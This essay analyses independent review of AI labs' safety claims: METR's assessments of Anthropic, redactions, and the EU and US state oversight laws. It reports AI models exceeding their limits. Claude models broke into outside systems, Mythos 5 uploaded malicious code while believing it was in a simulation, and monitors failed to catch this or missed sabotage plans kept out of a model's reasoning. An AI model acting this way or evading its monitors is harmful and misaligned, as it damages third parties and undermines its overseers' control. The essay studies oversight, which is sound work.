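METR has also tested companies' defences directly, first during its three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. According to METR's list of publications, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported in October on three weeks of similar work at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities. Reviewers can find a weak argument about monitoring by reading documents, but they have to try to defeat the monitors to learn how well they work.

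### A low rating that depends on limited abilities

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment only on the company's internal report. They thought the "low" rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

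Anthropic's internal report contained examples that the company had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Readers cannot see the examples to judge whether they agree. Under Milgrom's model, readers should assume that omitted material is no better than what was published, and anyone who had done so would have been closer to the truth here.

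The reviewers also said they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the rating is correct. Suppose that reviewers endorse 95% of correct "low" ratings and, because hidden misalignment is hard to find, 60% of incorrect ones. Their endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which should raise an outsider's confidence in the rating from 80% to about 86%. These figures are invented, but METR's doubt about its own methods is a reason to assume that reviewers would endorse a large share of incorrect ratings.

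A rating that depends on models' limited abilities also goes out of date as the models improve. The rating covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its review on 20 October, 97 days later. By then, METR was near the end of a separate investigation into how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR published the results in two documents on 5 November. In one, METR reviewed the August report's section on automated research, using the private version that Anthropic had provided. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

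The other assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen staff members. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing use, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, so it reviewed the company's measurements without repeating them.

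Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to compare models over time. The index combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny notes that this is about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

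The interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for uncertainty about how to do the analysis. When METR made different choices, such as assuming a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, which is outside the original interval. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

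| Question | METR's answer | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster have Anthropic's benchmark scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast | Scores of released models, but not of the internal ones |
| Does faster growth in training compute explain it? | No, with confidence | Little, because the data are internal |
| How much of the increase comes from AI? | Roughly 80%, with substantial uncertainty | METR's general reasoning, but not all the evidence |
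| Will something soon stop further acceleration? | METR saw no obvious obstacle over the next year | The conclusion, but not the redacted analysis |

The internal models are especially important to the first answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models fit that explanation less well. The public therefore lacks the data that would best distinguish a single jump from a continuing acceleration, which have very different implications for the next year.

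METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase was subjective. If the rate doubled, that estimate implies that everything else would have raised it by only about 20%. METR thought other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people had often skipped experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

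In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for the computers to run it, so the company's models won't necessarily improve 12 times faster.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but cautions that it is unclear how far it extends to more complex, real-world work. The result also seems to have surprised METR's team, which is some reassurance that they did not just find what they were looking for. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

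If the estimate is right, the 97 days between the date of Anthropic's misalignment rating and METR's review of it included as much progress as about 194 days at the old rate. A reassurance based on what models could not do in July may have been out of date by the equivalent of half a year's progress at the old rate when METR endorsed it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic said publicly that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two, although its private central estimate was only just below two. Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

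METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's measurements, so the data could not establish whether the true figure was above or below two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high partly supports its wording, but readers needed the estimate to understand how close to two the company thought the figure was.

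In the public report, Anthropic did warn that it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were "saturating" (Benzinga, 2026). Models scored so well that the tests no longer captured further improvement. A careful reader would have known that the evidence against a factor of two was getting weaker, but not that the company's central estimate had almost reached two.

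Anthropic's figure and METR's headline estimate also measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared the rate at which models improved with the rate in an earlier period, when AI was already helping a little. On METR's rough figures, AI sped up progress in October by a factor of about 1.7 (the overall factor of 2 divided by the 1.2 due to other changes). Counting the help AI gave in the earlier period would raise that figure somewhat. METR's "twice as fast" therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's August statement was false.

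METR researcher Ajeya Cotra drew a stronger conclusion from the assessment, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic can reasonably dispute this, but outsiders cannot settle the question without much of the evidence that the company removed.

### What Anthropic withheld, and from whom

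Anthropic's redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of what might slow further progress. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Readers can get a rough idea of how much the hidden evidence mattered by comparing METR's two ranges. The benchmark analysis alone gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, while METR's overall view was that 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because METR calculated the first and used judgement for the second. But they suggest that the hidden evidence raised METR's low estimates more than its high ones, by making METR doubt that there had been almost no acceleration. Readers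 can't make a similar comparison for the cause of the acceleration, so they must mostly take METR's 80% figure on trust.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

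Anthropic gave the same reasons when it refused to show the unredacted assessment to the House of Commons committee. The committee was not a competitor, but sharing the assessment would have created another copy to protect. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in the first and probed its systems in the second, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A reading room at Anthropic's offices would have avoided most of the risk of a leak.

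Legislators can sometimes force companies to disclose what they have redacted. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a condition of it, but he also recommends that the US Congress use a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, to get the full version. The case for doing so is strong because most details about the technology's risks have come from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

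### The break-in that surfaced before the review began

Preparing for an outside investigation can expose a problem before the investigators read anything. Anthropic disclosed three of its four known break-ins on 30 July 2026. Staff found the fourth later, while gathering transcripts for METR, after their first search had missed it. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

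Anthropic had first searched where it thought such transcripts might be. Gathering the records for someone else gave staff a reason to check whether the collection was complete. A regulator could get some of this benefit by requiring companies to prepare full records for inspection, even if it had time to read only a sample.

METR signed an agreement to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. An investigation with this access provides much better evidence than a company's report on itself, because the investigators can look for cases the company left out.

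Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three cases. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was simulated. After further tests, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued its tasks recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Anyone who had accepted the July account would have thought that fixing the internet connection solved most of the problem.

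In one example of weak monitoring, Anthropic's later tests showed that a new set of monitors that read Claude's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case. In that case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software repository. The model had concluded that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that claim. Anthropic says other safeguards would have blocked the attack, including the filters on its public products and its new live monitors.

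Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can read each step and decide whether the model ignored evidence that its target was real. They cannot repeat the company's most informative experiments, because those need a version of the model without its cyber safeguards. In these experiments, Anthropic restarted the model partway through the attack and made the evidence that the internet was real clearer, and the model usually continued.

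### How to read a redaction statement

METR now states in its reviews whether the developer could remove material and whether the removals affected its findings. Readers can easily miss how precise these statements are and assume they guarantee more than they do.

| Review | What METR stated | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report, October 2025 | The redactions were small and justified, and only a few mattered to its assessment | The content of those few |
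| Automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions | Internal tests and monitoring that the report only summarised |
| Four companies, May 2026 | No further redactions were important, except where noted | Evidence that METR considered unimportant |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review | The parts of Anthropic's own report that it had redacted |
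| Research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence | Most of the basis for METR's conclusions about risk |

When a review states that "no redactions were made", readers first need to check which document the statement covers. METR's October 2026 review was published without redactions, but it assessed an internal report that the public could read only in part, so the statement did not mean that all the evidence was public.

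A document without redactions can also rest on hidden evidence. In the second version of its May review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR explains that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. Anthropic had summarised this evidence instead of blacking it out, so the report had no visible gaps. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the full evidence.

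Readers can check whether the reviewer says the redactions mattered to the conclusion. The reviewer decides which redactions are important, and another expert might disagree. The best statements therefore describe each important omission and name the finding that depends on it, as METR did in October 2025. A reader who distrusts a hidden estimate can then discount only the claims that rest on it.

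## What the law requires of developers' safety evidence

METR could read Anthropic's private evidence only because Anthropic agreed to show it. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to produce evidence about severe risks. The laws differ most in who can read the full version of that evidence. None requires anyone outside the company to repeat the developer's tests.

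| Regime | Outsiders entitled to unredacted evidence | What outsiders must do | Highest penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that sign its code | The European AI Office and, for their own tests, outside evaluators | Test the model before release, with two exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | $1 million |
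| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody, unless the state adds a rule | Nothing | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | A private auditor | Audit the developer's compliance every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and New York accept the developer's own account and penalize false statements, while Illinois will also require a review. The European code requires new tests by outsiders, who do not have to repeat the developer's own tests.

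### The European code

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code.

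The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the code, is much more specific than the Act. A developer that has signed the code must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, by the time it releases a model. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. The developer also includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks, a description of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

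Five samples can show what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on its results. If a grading fault affected 10% of the runs, five random samples would more likely than not miss it. The AI Office can ask for a larger set.

The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The public gets summaries, but AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls even these summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had released no safety framework.

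A developer that signs the code must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the developer made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. It must justify the omission in its Model Report. The first exception is easier to apply to a skill such as chemistry, which testers can compare across models, than to alignment. Developers may often be able to use the second, since few organisations can do this work.

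The evaluators must get "adequate" access. The examples given include the model's activations, its gradients (how a small change to each of the model's numbers would alter its output), its reasoning text, its scores for each possible next word, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Because these are only examples, a developer can argue that less access is adequate for a particular test.

The code makes it easier for outsiders to repeat tests after a model's release. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning text and a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and they normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. An evaluator would still need the developer's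 questions and grading rules to repeat the tests exactly.

The code is much less useful to outsiders who want to know about a model like Anthropic's Model 2, because a developer must produce a Model Report only for models it puts on the market. Model 2 might appear in another model's report, because the developer must describe there in general terms how it will use AI to develop that other model further.

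The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. Under Article 92 of the Act, it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can therefore repeat a developer's test, as the FAA can, but is not required to. Article 101 allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information as well as for breaking the rules.

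### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. This includes harm from a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", so the law covers some alignment claims.

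A large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. This information can go in a system card. The developer can comply without using any outside evaluators, as long as it says so.

SB 53 also covers models that only the developer's staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models. The office would probably receive a summary about Model 2, which is more than the European code guarantees. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no right to see the underlying tests.

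A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That version would be useful in a later investigation, but nobody checks the redactions when the developer makes them.

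SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. According to an analysis for the state legislature, concessions made during debate on the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, made the assessments of internal models confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

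New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The revised law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not give the attorney general this access. It largely copies California's rules on summaries, redactions and false statements.

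New York, unlike California, lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to obtain unredacted evidence without waiting for another law.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an annual independent audit to a similar set of duties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too. The requirement begins in 2028, giving auditors about a year and a half from the law's signing to build their expertise.

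The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old terms. The law also does not provide for anyone to re-check the auditor's work.

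The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the main section of the law. A lenient auditor could do this by checking that the developer has a framework, reviews it every year and publishes the right summaries. The same section also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a stricter auditor could compare a published claim with the private evidence and perhaps ask to rerun a test, though the law requires neither step.

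State officials are entitled to see less than the auditor. They receive a redacted report, and *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. But the law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them.

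### Reporting incidents

All four regimes require developers to report certain incidents, and these incidents can show that an earlier reassurance was wrong. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The states' definition of an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone.

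The four break-ins by Claude models would probably fall outside this definition, since they injured nobody and the models attacked other organisations' computers rather than Anthropic's monitoring. Under the state laws, some of the most useful evidence about alignment can therefore remain private because the harm was small. The European code has a broader category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and requires an initial report within five days. A developer could still dispute whether a particular break-in was serious enough.

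### One redacted report under two regimes

Suppose a developer releases a model in Europe and California and publishes a report rating the risk of losing control of it as "low". The report says the developer's monitors catch most attempts at sabotage, but the developer has blacked out the figures. In the private version, the monitors caught 60% of planted attempts overall and only 20% of those in which the model kept its plan out of its written reasoning.

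In California, officials would receive the same redacted report as everyone else. The developer might say it removed the figures because they would help attackers, and officials could not judge that claim without seeing the figures. "Most" is accurate because 60% is more than half, so the attorney general would have little reason to suspect that the statement was misleading. The 20% figure would probably stay hidden unless an employee responsible for assessing such risks reported it. SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation, and the attorney general could then investigate and try to obtain the unredacted report.

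If the developer has signed the European code, the AI Office should receive both figures by the time of release, because they are test results relevant to the risk. Its staff could ask for more transcripts, question the "low" rating, or use the Commission's powers to have experts test the monitors with the model. They might still accept the rating if other safeguards were strong, but they would know the most worrying figure when they decided.

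The penalties for hiding the figure would also differ. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $1 million for one violation in California, and up to $300 million in Europe.

The public would not learn the figures under either regime. Californians could at least see that the developer had removed something and read its reason for doing so, while Europeans who saw only a summary might not know that anything was missing.

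### Testing without legal force

Government testers have run some of the most demanding outside tests of new models, but only with the developers' consent. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AISI also tests models by agreement, so Anthropic could release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it.

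In an accord with the White House, AI companies have also pledged to use outside evaluators. A company that broke the pledge would risk harm to its reputation but not a fine. Companies could give the pledge some legal force by including it in the frameworks they publish under state law, because the states can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel those who break them. The law requires most brokers to join FINRA. An AI body without similar legal backing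 could test only the companies that chose to take part, and a company that disliked its result could leave.

Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Competitors have the skill to do this and no reason to be lenient, but they could gain from exaggerating faults. Each company would also have to show its newest models to the rivals it most wants to keep them from.

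Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for outside teams with "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

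That 60-day wait could be especially useful for checking evidence about unreleased models. It includes about 43 working days, much more than outside evaluators have usually had before a release, but it would help only if they had access from the first day.

Several bills would turn parts of these proposals into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan US House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to host outside evaluators. The draft Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers, which could make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified or friendly auditor. A New York State Senate bill would add annual third-party checks. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

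### Objections from both sides

Critics who think the duties are too weak can point out that states judge each developer against a framework it writes itself. A state can fine a developer for breaking a promise but not for promising too little. A promise to delay a release if monitors miss more than 10% of planted attacks is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" the monitoring results. The laws therefore give a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove the precise commitments that would be most useful to outsiders.

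Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. Of the four regimes, only the European one lets an authority restrict or recall a model because the authority considers its risk unacceptable.

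The European authority may lack the staff to use its powers well. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, change how it recruits and start a unit to follow new developments. A regulator with too few specialists could miss a weak argument even in an unredacted report, as the FAA did when its engineers read Boeing's documents without understanding MCAS.

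Companies object that the rules demand more than the law or the science supports. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission on the draft code in the German parliament's lobbying register, pointed out that the AI Act allows either internal or external testing and asked for outside assessment to be voluntary. The final code kept the requirement for outside assessment but added an exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator.

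Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but none exist for auditing alignment claims. This gap would be a much more serious problem if the law required auditors to certify alignment, but it requires them only to check records.

Critics also complain that such rules protect the largest companies from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The state laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their most expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, a level 1 audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about 0.1% of that revenue, and a $1 million level 2 audit would cost 0.2%.

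The European threshold depends on computing power instead of revenue, so it could cover more small companies over time. The people who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports.

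The complaint about competition applies more strongly to an industry standards body. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI designed the tests and a later law made them compulsory, new companies would have to pass tests written by their largest competitors. Those tests might also leave out dangers that all three companies would prefer not to measure. A government could reduce both risks by approving the tests itself and letting outside scientists help decide what they cover.
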